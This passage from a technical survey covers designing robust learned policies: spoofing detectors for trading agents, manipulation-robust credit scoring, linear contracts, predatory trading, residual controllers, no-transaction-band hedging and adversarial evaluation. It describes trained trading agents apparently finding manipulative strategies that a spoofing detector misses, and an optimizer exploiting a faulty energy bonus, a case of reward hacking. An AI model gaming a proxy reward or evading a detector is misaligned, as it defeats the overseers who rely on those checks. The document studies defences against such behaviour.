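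| Trader | Mean daily profit | Mean detector score (0 to 1) | Mean daily loss of each vulnerable trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Detector reduces reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
| Detector changes action choice | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the detector allows high profits without spoofing. If so, the restriction cost about $20,000 a day. But the vulnerable traders lost almost 50 times as much to the traders with a detector as to the restricted one, and an honest policy that Byrd wrote by hand earned only $517. The traders with a detector may therefore have found ways to mislead others that it did not detect. It had learned from variations of a single hand-written spoofing strategy, and Byrd notes that this kind of guidance can only inhibit behavior that the detector recognizes.

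Removing the actions works without a detector, but also prevents their legitimate uses. The market makers in the earlier experiments could not operate under this restriction, because they profit from resting orders and replace them constantly.

### Scoring rules that people game

People can change their behavior to suit a rule used to make decisions about them. Some lenders in Kenya, for example, use data from applicants' phones to decide how much to lend. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about a man who used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule and took $30,000 in one day. Keeping a rule secret may therefore only delay its exploitation.

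Their method keeps the rule linear but trains it to anticipate how people will respond. Suppose the score is α + βx, where x is a behavior such as the number of calls a person makes. Moving x away from its natural level x̄ costs person i

½cᵢ(x − x̄)².

If each extra point of score is worth 1 to the person, their best response is

x = x̄ + β/cᵢ,

which raises their score by β²/cᵢ. If everyone had the same cost, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the designer could cancel the rise by lowering α. The harm comes from differences in cost, because people who can change their behavior cheaply then score higher than otherwise similar people.

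For example, suppose the correct score is 3x̄, natural behavior has a variance of 1, and cᵢ is 1 for a random half of the people and 10 for the rest. Standard training gives β = 3, which fits the original data perfectly. Once people respond, half of the scores rise by 9 and half by 0.9. Even with the best α, the mean squared error is 16.4. Setting β to 1.5 understates the real differences between people but reduces the error to 3.3.

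Björkegren and colleagues ran a simulation with three behaviors. Standard regression had a squared error of 0.25 on the training data and about 4,200 once people adjusted their behavior to the rule. When the rule was repeatedly retrained on the new behavior, it kept switching between two sets of weights, and its error was still above 1,000 after 1,000 rounds. A rule designed to account for manipulation had an error of about 7 both before and after people responded.

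They then tested the method on 1,557 people in Kenya who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. In some weeks, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 3 shillings for each evening text message. The responses showed how hard each behavior was to change. According to the 2026 appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, the cost coefficient for outgoing calls was about 14 times that for outgoing texts.

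In later weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule or one that anticipated manipulation, and they either disclosed its formula or kept it secret. Both kinds of rule were linear and used only a few behaviors.

Disclosure reduced the performance of standard rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of rules that anticipated manipulation by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). For the same experiment, earlier drafts reported losses of 23% and about 8% in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), and 17% and 6% in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023). In every version, anticipating manipulation removed more than half of the loss.

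This protection barely reduced accuracy when the rule stayed secret. For the rule that predicted income, the typical error estimated in the appendix was $3.58 for the manipulation-aware version and $3.57 for the standard one. When the rule was disclosed, the estimates were $3.59 for the manipulation-aware version and $3.88 for the standard one. For a rule that predicted intelligence test scores, the two versions had almost the same error whether or not the rule was disclosed. These figures come from the estimated model of how people respond, not from measured payments.

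Both kinds of rule were linear, so the improvement came from training against a response, as in the market-making experiments. The linear form still made the method practical, because it gives a simple formula for each person's best response and participants could understand the disclosed rule.

### Contracts that pay a share of output

The Kenyan method needs data on how people respond. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll studied how to choose a contract without such data. In his model, a principal pays an agent according to output y but knows only some of the actions the agent can take. The principal judges each contract by the lowest profit it could produce, whatever other actions the agent can take.

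*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states the result. Suppose that both sides care only about average earnings, payments cannot be negative, the agent breaks ties in the principal's favor, and at least one known action produces more than it costs. Then there is an optimal contract of the form

w(y) = αy,

which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

A short calculation shows how much such a contract guarantees. Let the known action produce R on average and cost the agent c. The agent can always earn αR − c by taking it, so any action the agent prefers must pay at least that much. Since costs cannot be negative, the chosen action must produce at least R − c/α on average. The principal keeps a share 1 − α and so earns at least

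(1 − α)(R − c/α).

The guarantee is highest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². If R = $100 and c = $25, the best share is one half and the guarantee is $25.

A threshold contract instead pays the agent $50 if output reaches $60. With the known action, either contract leaves the principal $50 and the agent $25. But the agent may also have a free action that produces $60 with a probability of 51% and nothing otherwise. Under the threshold contract, the agent prefers this action because it pays $25.50 on average, and the principal earns an average of only $5.10. Under the half-share contract, the action pays the agent an average of only $15.30, so the agent rejects it.

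The contract guarantees that the principal earns at least (1 − α)/α times what the agent earns after costs, so the agent cannot do well while the principal gets almost nothing. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* explains the result by saying that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal, which is slightly too strong. Under the half-share contract, a free action that always produces $51 would raise the agent's earnings from $25 to $25.50 but cut the principal's profit from $50 to $25.50.

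Unlike in the market-making and phone experiments, the form itself provides the protection here. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that linear contracts also give the best guarantee if the principal knows the average output of each action but not how output varies. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) proves a similar result, using the fact that the average payment under a linear contract depends only on average output. The best guarantee may still be poor, because the worst-case shortfall from the optimal contract in this setting grows in proportion to the number of actions.

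*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* extends the argument to scoring rules like those of the Kenyan lenders. If the designer knows only some of the ways people can change their behavior, for any nonlinear rule there is a linear one with at least as good a guarantee. Finding the best linear rule is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

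### Forced sellers and scheduled trades

In *Predatory Trading* (2005), Brunnermeier and Pedersen study what happens when traders know that someone else has to sell. These traders sell at the same time, which pushes the price down further, and buy back later at the lower price.

Suppose a fund has to sell 10,000 shares evenly over ten days. The price starts at $50 and falls by one cent for every 100 shares sold. Trading alone, the fund receives an average of $49.50 per share, and the price ends at $49. Now suppose a predator sells 1,000 shares a day for the first five days and buys them back after the fund finishes. The price falls to $48.50 before recovering to $49. The predator earns $3,750, and the fund receives $3,750 less than it would have alone.

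In this example, trades move the price in proportion to their size, so no one can profit by trading with the market alone. The predator profits because it can predict the fund's next sale, even if it knows nothing about the shares' value.

Funds that invest in commodity futures make predictable trades every month or so, because they have to sell contracts that are about to expire and buy later ones. Traders call this rolling. Many funds follow an index with published roll dates. Mou estimated in 2011 that price pressure around one major index's rolls had cost its investors an average of 3.6% a year since 2000.

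Bessembinder and co-authors studied a large oil fund's rolls in 2016 and reached a more favorable conclusion. On roll days, more traders offered to take the other side of trades, and spreads were narrower. They argue that predators profit only if a trade's effect on the price lasts. If prices recover quickly, other traders earn more by buying what the fund sells. Announcing a trade in advance can also reassure them that the fund is not acting on private information.

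Both studies could be right, because Mou looked at price changes around the rolls, while Bessembinder and co-authors looked mainly at trading conditions during them. Traders could push prices against a fund before its roll and still offer narrow spreads on the day. Mou also found that trading ahead of the index became less profitable as more capital competed to do it, so the cost of being predictable can change over time.

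### Update timing and jamming

An attacker trying to block a controller's commands might also benefit from knowing when it sends them. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, tested this on a simulated pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a drone. For each, they compared a conventional controller that sent commands at short, regular intervals with controllers that had learned to send them less often. They then trained an adversary to interrupt the commands.

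Regular timing was not consistently the greater weakness. On the cart, longer gaps between updates gave the adversary better opportunities, while the regular controller had no timing pattern worth exploiting. On the pendulum, timing attacks carefully gave the adversary little advantage against any controller. On the drone, it helped even against the regular one.

Frequent updates are easy to predict, but the gaps between them are short. The comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the controllers also chose different commands. The adversary eventually made every controller fail, so none of these schedules was a sufficient defense by itself.

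### When randomizing helps

Randomizing can protect a predictable policy if the opponent has to commit before seeing the result of the random draw and the opponent's best response depends strongly on that result. Matching pennies meets both conditions, so an opponent can't exploit a player who mixes heads and tails in the right proportions.

Linear contracts are a less obvious example. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) gives a new proof that Carroll's linear contract is optimal among deterministic contracts. A random choice between two linear contracts can guarantee the principal more. In the earlier example, suppose the principal pays the agent a quarter of output with 40% probability and half with 60% probability. The agent learns the share before acting, but the set of available actions does not depend on which share is drawn.

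Let y₁ be the agent's average output at the quarter share and y₂ its average output at the half share. At the half share, the agent must earn at least $25, so the chosen action costs at most y₂/2 − 25. The same action at the quarter share would earn the agent at least

y₂/4 − (y₂/2 − 25) = 25 − y₂/4.

The agent's actual choice at the quarter share earns no more than y₁/4, so y₁ + y₂ must be at least $100. The principal's average profit is 0.4 × 0.75 × y₁ + 0.6 × 0.5 × y₂, or 0.3(y₁ + y₂), which is at least $30, compared with the $25 guaranteed by the best fixed share. An action that lowers output at one share leads to higher output at the other, so no set of actions can be the worst case for both shares.

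A fund can make it riskier for others to trade ahead of its rebalancing by randomizing the date. Suppose the fund's sale lowers the price by 0.1%, and the price normally varies by 1% a day. A trader who knows the date needs to hold a position for only one day. If the sale is equally likely on any of the next ten days, the trader has to hold the position for 5.5 days on average, which raises the risk from 1% to about 2.3% for the same expected gain. In exchange, the fund spends a few more days away from its target. Randomizing helps a forced seller less, because a trader can sell immediately and wait until the forced seller has finished.

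Randomizing the weights makes the Kenyan scoring rules worse because it adds error to the scores without reducing manipulation. In that model, a person who does not know the exact weights responds to the average weights, and so manipulates just as they would if the weights were fixed at that average.

Opponents can learn a randomly drawn rule if it stays in place for a year, so the designer has to keep drawing new ones. However, a guarantee that holds for each rule separately can fail when the rule changes. For example, a dealer who draws a new arbitrage-free set of option prices for every customer might sell an option for $9 and soon afterward buy it back for $10.

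## Building a policy class and choosing how tight to make it

Each policy form described so far stops some exploiters but not others, so a designer has to decide which exploiters to stop before choosing a form.

### From an exploiter to a functional form

The hotel valve shows the steps. The exploiter is the optimizer, which can earn the faulty energy bonus by keeping a valve shut while the room overheats. The property that would stop it is that the valve must open when the room is warm. The designer then looks for a form in which every member has that property. Suppose the hotel already has a trusted rule that maps the room's temperature to a valve opening u₀, in percent. The new policy could be

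u = u₀ + 10 · tanh(network output).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the network can change the opening by at most ten percentage points. If the trusted rule calls for 60%, the valve opens to at least 50% whatever the network's weights are. The designer leaves the network's size, inputs and weights free, because restricting them would do nothing more to keep the valve open.

This form stops the valve from staying shut in warm rooms because the designer derived the property from the exploit. A speed limit, a Lipschitz bound or guaranteed stability would still let the valve stay shut. To check the result, the designer can train a policy in the class to cause the harm deliberately, here by rewarding it for overheating the room. That policy would hold the valve ten points below the trusted rule's setting, and the resulting overheating would show how much harm the class still allows.

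Other threats require other properties, such as a Lipschitz bound against false sensor readings or the Youla form against instability. If the designer cannot name an exploit, an adversary may find one, as one did for the simulated market makers.

### Building in, projecting and penalizing

A property built into the policy's form holds for every setting of the weights, including those reached during training. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* compares a correction with built-in local stability to ordinary networks, each added to the same linear control law. The stable version reached a lower training loss in fewer episodes. One ordinary network became unstable and never finished training, although another type eventually reached a similar loss. In tests on Doyle's system by Barbara and colleagues, networks without built-in stability were also very sensitive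 to the learning rate. A slightly lower rate produced almost no improvement over the base controller, and a higher one caused large swings in cost.

Projection suits a property that the designer can compute but cannot write as a formula for the weights. It usually needs a model while the policy runs and a calculation for every command. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) projects the weights of a learned correction instead of its commands. The correction's last layer starts at zero, so training begins from a controller known to be safe.

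A penalty is the easiest to add, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will have the desired property during training. *Learning Neural Feedback Linearization for Data-driven Systems via Augmented Lagrangian* (2026) trains a controller to cancel a system's nonlinear behavior and penalizes violations of a mathematical constraint. The violation started small, rose as the network fitted the data, and then fell toward zero, so stopping midway would have left a larger violation than at the start. Penalties therefore suit preferences such as smooth movement, where a small violation does little harm. If a single violation could destroy equipment, the designer should build the property into the policy or enforce it by projection.

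### A trusted law plus a bounded correction

The valve policy is a residual policy, which adds a learned correction to an existing controller. *Res-HIL* (2026) reports that Johannink and co-authors used one to improve a conventional controller on a real assembly task, and that Silver and co-authors used them to correct hand-designed and predictive controllers.

Limiting the size of the correction limits both the good and the harm it can do. Take the earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with the trusted law −0.9x and a correction r that never exceeds ε in size. Then

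x′ = 0.3x + r + w.

Without a correction, a constant disturbance of 1 moves the state by 1/0.7 = 1.43. If the correction is limited to ε = 0.3, the best correction reduces this to 1.0 and the worst raises it to 1.86. With no disturbance, an unlimited correction of 0.8x would make the state grow by 10% per step, but the same limit keeps the correction from pushing the state beyond 0.43. This bound holds for any network input and any errors in the training data, provided the trusted law works from every state the system can reach.

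In *Structured Control Nets for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srouji, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2018) also added a linear rule to a network, but they trained both together and did not limit the network's output. Across simulated robots, the combined policy with 16 units per hidden layer earned 13% to 18% more reward over the course of training than an ordinary network with 64. It also lost less reward when they added random noise to the observations or actions. When they chose the best size of each type for each task, the combined policy ended with the higher reward in only 7 of 12 tasks.

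The two parts depended on each other. Without the linear part, the network earned less than a tenth as much as a network of the same size trained alone. The linear part alone earned about two thirds as much as a separately trained linear policy. So although structured control nets learn efficiently, they contain no trusted control law to fall back on.

Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, measured what limits on the correction do. They froze a walking policy for a simulated four-legged robot, then more than doubled the friction in the middle of each run. A correction learned during the run from tracking errors. The table shows the average number of steps before the robot regained half of its lost reward, for corrections built from different numbers of features:

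| Limits on the correction | 1,000 features | 2,500 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no recovery | no recovery | no recovery |
| Size | 3,751 | 3,834 | 777 |
| Size and direction | 451 | 448 | 489 |
| Size, direction and recent performance | 400 | 409 | 448 |
| All of these, adjusted for each joint | 201 | 189 | 339 |

The frozen policy did not recover by itself either, so an unlimited correction did not help at any width. The limit on direction shrinks any part of the correction that opposes the frozen policy's command. It made the largest difference at the two smaller widths, but it relies on the frozen policy still being roughly right after the change. When motors weakened beyond what the frozen policy could handle, the corrected policy failed too.

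In other experiments, the exact limit mattered less. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, corrected robot policies that had learned from demonstrations. Too small a limit could lower the final success rate, and too large a limit slowed learning. Between these extremes, limits from 0.1 to 0.5 gave similar final success at pushing a chair, as did limits from 0.03 to 0.1 at stacking cubes. *From Imitation to Refinement* (2024) varied the scale of the correction from 0.01 to 1 on an assembly task and found very similar performance. It kept the amount of random exploration the same at every scale, which suggests that a small correction helps learning mainly by preventing wild movements early in training. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that small corrections also make it harder to detect during training which corrections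 improve the result.

Residual policies can also handle delicate tasks. In *RoboPSer*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) added a scaled-down correction to the controller of a robot hand that spins pens. The hand's success rate over ten tasks rose from 0 to 98%, but they had also improved the simulator and the base controller, so the correction accounts for only part of the gain.

### Hedging inside a no-transaction band

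If a designer has no trusted rule to correct, the known solution to a simpler problem can supply the policy's form. For example, a dealer who sells a call option can offset the risk by holding some of the underlying shares. Without trading costs, the dealer constantly adjusts the holding to match the delta, which is the right number of shares under the Black-Scholes formula. Constant adjustment is expensive when each trade costs a fixed percentage of its value.

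Davis and co-authors solved this problem in 1993 for ordinary options and one standard measure of risk aversion. Each extra share reduces the dealer's risk by less than the one before, so buying is worth its cost only below a certain holding, and selling only above some higher holding. The dealer should do nothing between these two levels and, outside them, trade only as far as the nearer one.

Imaki, Imajo and colleagues (2021), in *No-Transaction Band Network*, use this solution as the form of a neural policy:

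(low, high) = network(price, time left, volatility),
new holding = clip(old holding, low, high).

The network sets how far each edge of the no-transaction band lies from the delta. The best rule provably still has this form for other smooth risk preferences and for more complicated options, if the payoff is smooth enough and costs are small. Unconstrained deep hedging instead trains a network to choose the new holding directly, so that network has to take the old holding as an input and learn how each trade affects later ones.

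For small costs, an approximate formula puts each edge at a distance of

(3cSΓ² / 2λ)^(1/3)

from the delta, where c is the cost rate, S the share price, λ the dealer's risk aversion and Γ the rate at which the delta changes with the price. Take a 30-day option with a share price and strike of 1, a volatility of 20% and λ = 1. The delta is 0.51 and Γ is about 7. At a cost of 0.01%, the dealer should not trade while holding between 0.32 and 0.70 shares.

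Imaki and colleagues compared the extra amount a dealer would have to charge because of trading costs, so a lower figure means a better hedge. The table gives it in hundredths of a percent of the share price. A lookback option pays according to the highest price reached:

| Option and trading cost | Band network | Unconstrained network | Small-cost formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, 0.01% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
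| Call, 0.09% | 4.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Call, 0.67% | 5.7 | 17.7 | 27.6 |
| Lookback, 0.01% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Lookback, 0.09% | 3.7 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Lookback, 0.67% | 10.8 | 35.9 | 27.4 |

At the highest cost, the band network learned not to hedge the call. The unconstrained network could have represented that policy too, but it had not converged after 1,000 rounds of training. The band network needed fewer than 100, so the restriction helped by making a good policy easier to find. The band network's lookback result at the highest cost is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 14 between runs.

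These tests do not measure robustness to a wrong market model, because Imaki and colleagues trained and tested every policy in the same simulated market, with a constant volatility of 20%. If the true volatility were 30%, a dealer who priced the 30-day call assuming 20% would lose about 1.1% of the share price on average. This loss is three times the largest figure in the table. No hedging rule could recover it, because trading a share whose price has no trend earns nothing on average.

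The policy's form can also be wrong. If a trade's cost grows with the square of its size, a small enough trade always costs less than the risk it removes. It is then best to trade a little at a time instead of waiting until the position reaches the edge of a band.

### Three scores for each class

To decide how tight a class should be, a designer can build a series of classes, each containing the one before. For a residual policy, the classes could allow corrections of 0, 10%, 30% and 100% of the command range. The designer trains a policy in each class and plots three scores against class width: the training score, the score on data or simulators not used in training, and the score against an opponent trained from scratch to defeat the finished policy.

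The training score should never fall as the class widens, since the wider class contains every policy in the narrower one. If it falls, the search has failed, as it did for the unconstrained hedging network, and the designer should improve the training before attributing the drop to the class. The gap between the training and held-out scores estimates the optimism gap, and the drop from the held-out score to the score under attack estimates the worst-case loss.

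The numbers in this table are invented. The last three columns average the held-out and attacked scores, with different weights on the attacked one:

| Largest correction | Training | Held-out | Attacked | Weight 0% | Weight 50% | Weight 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 69 | 62 | 69 | 65.5 | **62.7** |
| 10% | 80 | 77 | 58 | 77 | **67.5** | 59.9 |
| 30% | 88 | 83 | 40 | **83** | 61.5 | 44.3 |
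| 100% | 94 | 80 | 15 | 80 | 47.5 | 21.5 |

The widest class has the best training score but is never the best choice. The 30% limit is best if the attacked score has a weight below 25%, the 10% limit is best between 25% and 67%, and the trusted law alone is best above 67%. If attacks occur in a known share of episodes, that share is a natural weight. A designer who cannot tolerate even one successful attack should put nearly all the weight on the attacked score.

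### Weak attackers and reused tests

A score measured under attack overstates robustness if the attacker is weak. Suppose a weak attacker in the invented example had cut the score of the 30% class only to 70. At a weight of 50%, that class would appear to be the best, with a score of 76.5, although its real score of 61.5 is six points below that of the 10% class.

*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested two adversarially trained policies for a simulated four-legged robot. They scored 3,765 and 3,694 under one learned attack, but 220 and 2,986 under a stronger one. A designer who tested only with the weaker attack would have chosen the first policy, which the stronger attack almost completely defeats. The designer should therefore test each class against several new attackers, trained with different methods and the same effort, and keep the lowest score.

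Choosing a class by its test score is also a search, so the chosen class's score tends to be too high. The problem grows if the designer keeps adjusting the classes and rerunning the same test. The held-out data then become training data, and the designer ends up patching the particular weaknesses that a fixed set of attackers finds. To avoid this, the designer can set aside some data and an attack method and use them only once, after making the final choice.

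### Alternatives to restriction

Adversarial training needs no named exploit, but it takes longer than ordinary training, and its protection depends on the opponents it used. Jayasinghe and colleagues compared the total reward of three simulated policies after a sudden change:

| Change | Ordinary policy | Adversarially trained | Ordinary policy with limited correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors 24% weaker | 9,562 | 10,425 | 13,520 |
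| Robot 15% heavier | 18,411 | 6,086 | 20,150 |
| Friction 2.1 times higher | 17,233 | 6,889 | 18,783 |

Adversarial training helped slightly with weaker motors but greatly hurt performance in the other two cases. These results come from one implementation, run by the developers of a competing method, and they varied widely between trials. The correction also had the advantage of learning after the change.

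Another alternative changes the objective. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward could be any reward whose correlation with the proxy is r in the situations that a trusted reference policy encounters. They then train the policy to do well under the worst such reward. Let P be the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. Let χ² measure how much its mix of states and actions differs from that of the reference policy. The policy's true improvement, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then at least

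r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

Any reward in the set is a mixture of the proxy and a part unrelated to it. The first term is what the policy gains from the proxy. The second is what it loses in the worst case, when the unrelated part penalizes every other change in its behavior. With r = 0.5 and P = 1, a policy with χ² = 1.2 improves on the reference policy by at least 0.11, while one with χ² = 2 could be up to 0.37 worse.

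This method covers many wrong rewards and doesn't restrict the policy's form, but it needs a good reference policy and a believable value of r. Assuming a larger r raises the guarantee for any policy that beats the reference on the proxy, even if that assumption is false. The guarantee also fails if the policy enters situations that the reference policy never encounters.

Liu, Sun and Zheng report better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalizes departures from the reference policy. But they chose r using the worst-case return, which is also one of their measures of success, and they left out test runs that entered situations new to the reference policy. To make the method less cautious, they tried restricting the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features. This helped when the features were right, but it helped less when the true reward depended on features missing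 from training.

A designer can also train several policies and choose among them at run time. Liu, Deng and colleagues start with one policy and repeatedly add another that beats every mixture of the existing ones against some attacker. During operation, the system draws one policy for each episode and gradually favors those that have earned more. With K policies and T episodes, its average reward per episode falls short of the best policy in the set by at most

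2H · √( K ln K / T ),

where H is the largest possible reward in an episode. For five policies and 800 episodes, this is 20% of H. In their tests, the system found the best policy against each fixed attacker within 800 episodes. The table compares a set of five policies with the strongest earlier method they tested. Each cell gives the score without an attack, then under the strongest attack:

| Task | Earlier method | Five policies |
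|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 2,579 | 3,652 / 2,896 |
| Walker2d | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,319 / 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,032 / 4,269 | 7,095 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 3,164 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

Training took about twice as long. Sets of at most three policies were enough to beat the earlier methods, but such small sets will not be enough for every task. Liu, Deng and colleagues construct an environment with two states and two actions in which a nearly optimal set needs at least 2^H policies.

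### Combining the methods

A restricted policy class is easy to combine with adversarial training, because training cannot remove a property that every member of the class has. The opponent only needs to expose the weaknesses that remain. But the class must be wide enough to contain a defense. If countering a false temperature reading requires moving the hotel valve by 30 points, a policy that can adjust the trusted rule's output by only 10 points cannot learn to do it.

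Worst-case reward optimization works well with a residual policy because the trusted control law can serve as the reference policy. The limit on the correction then restricts each command, and the χ² penalty restricts where those commands take the system over time.

Choosing between policies at run time can reduce the loss from fixing one width in advance. In the invented example, a system that keeps both the 10% and the 30% policies could learn to score nearly 83 when no one attacks and 58 under a constant attack. Keeping only the 10% policy would lose six points without an attack, and keeping only the 30% policy would lose 18 under attack. But the system has to try each policy to learn which is better, so if a single bad episode would be unacceptable, every policy in the set needs its own built-in limit.
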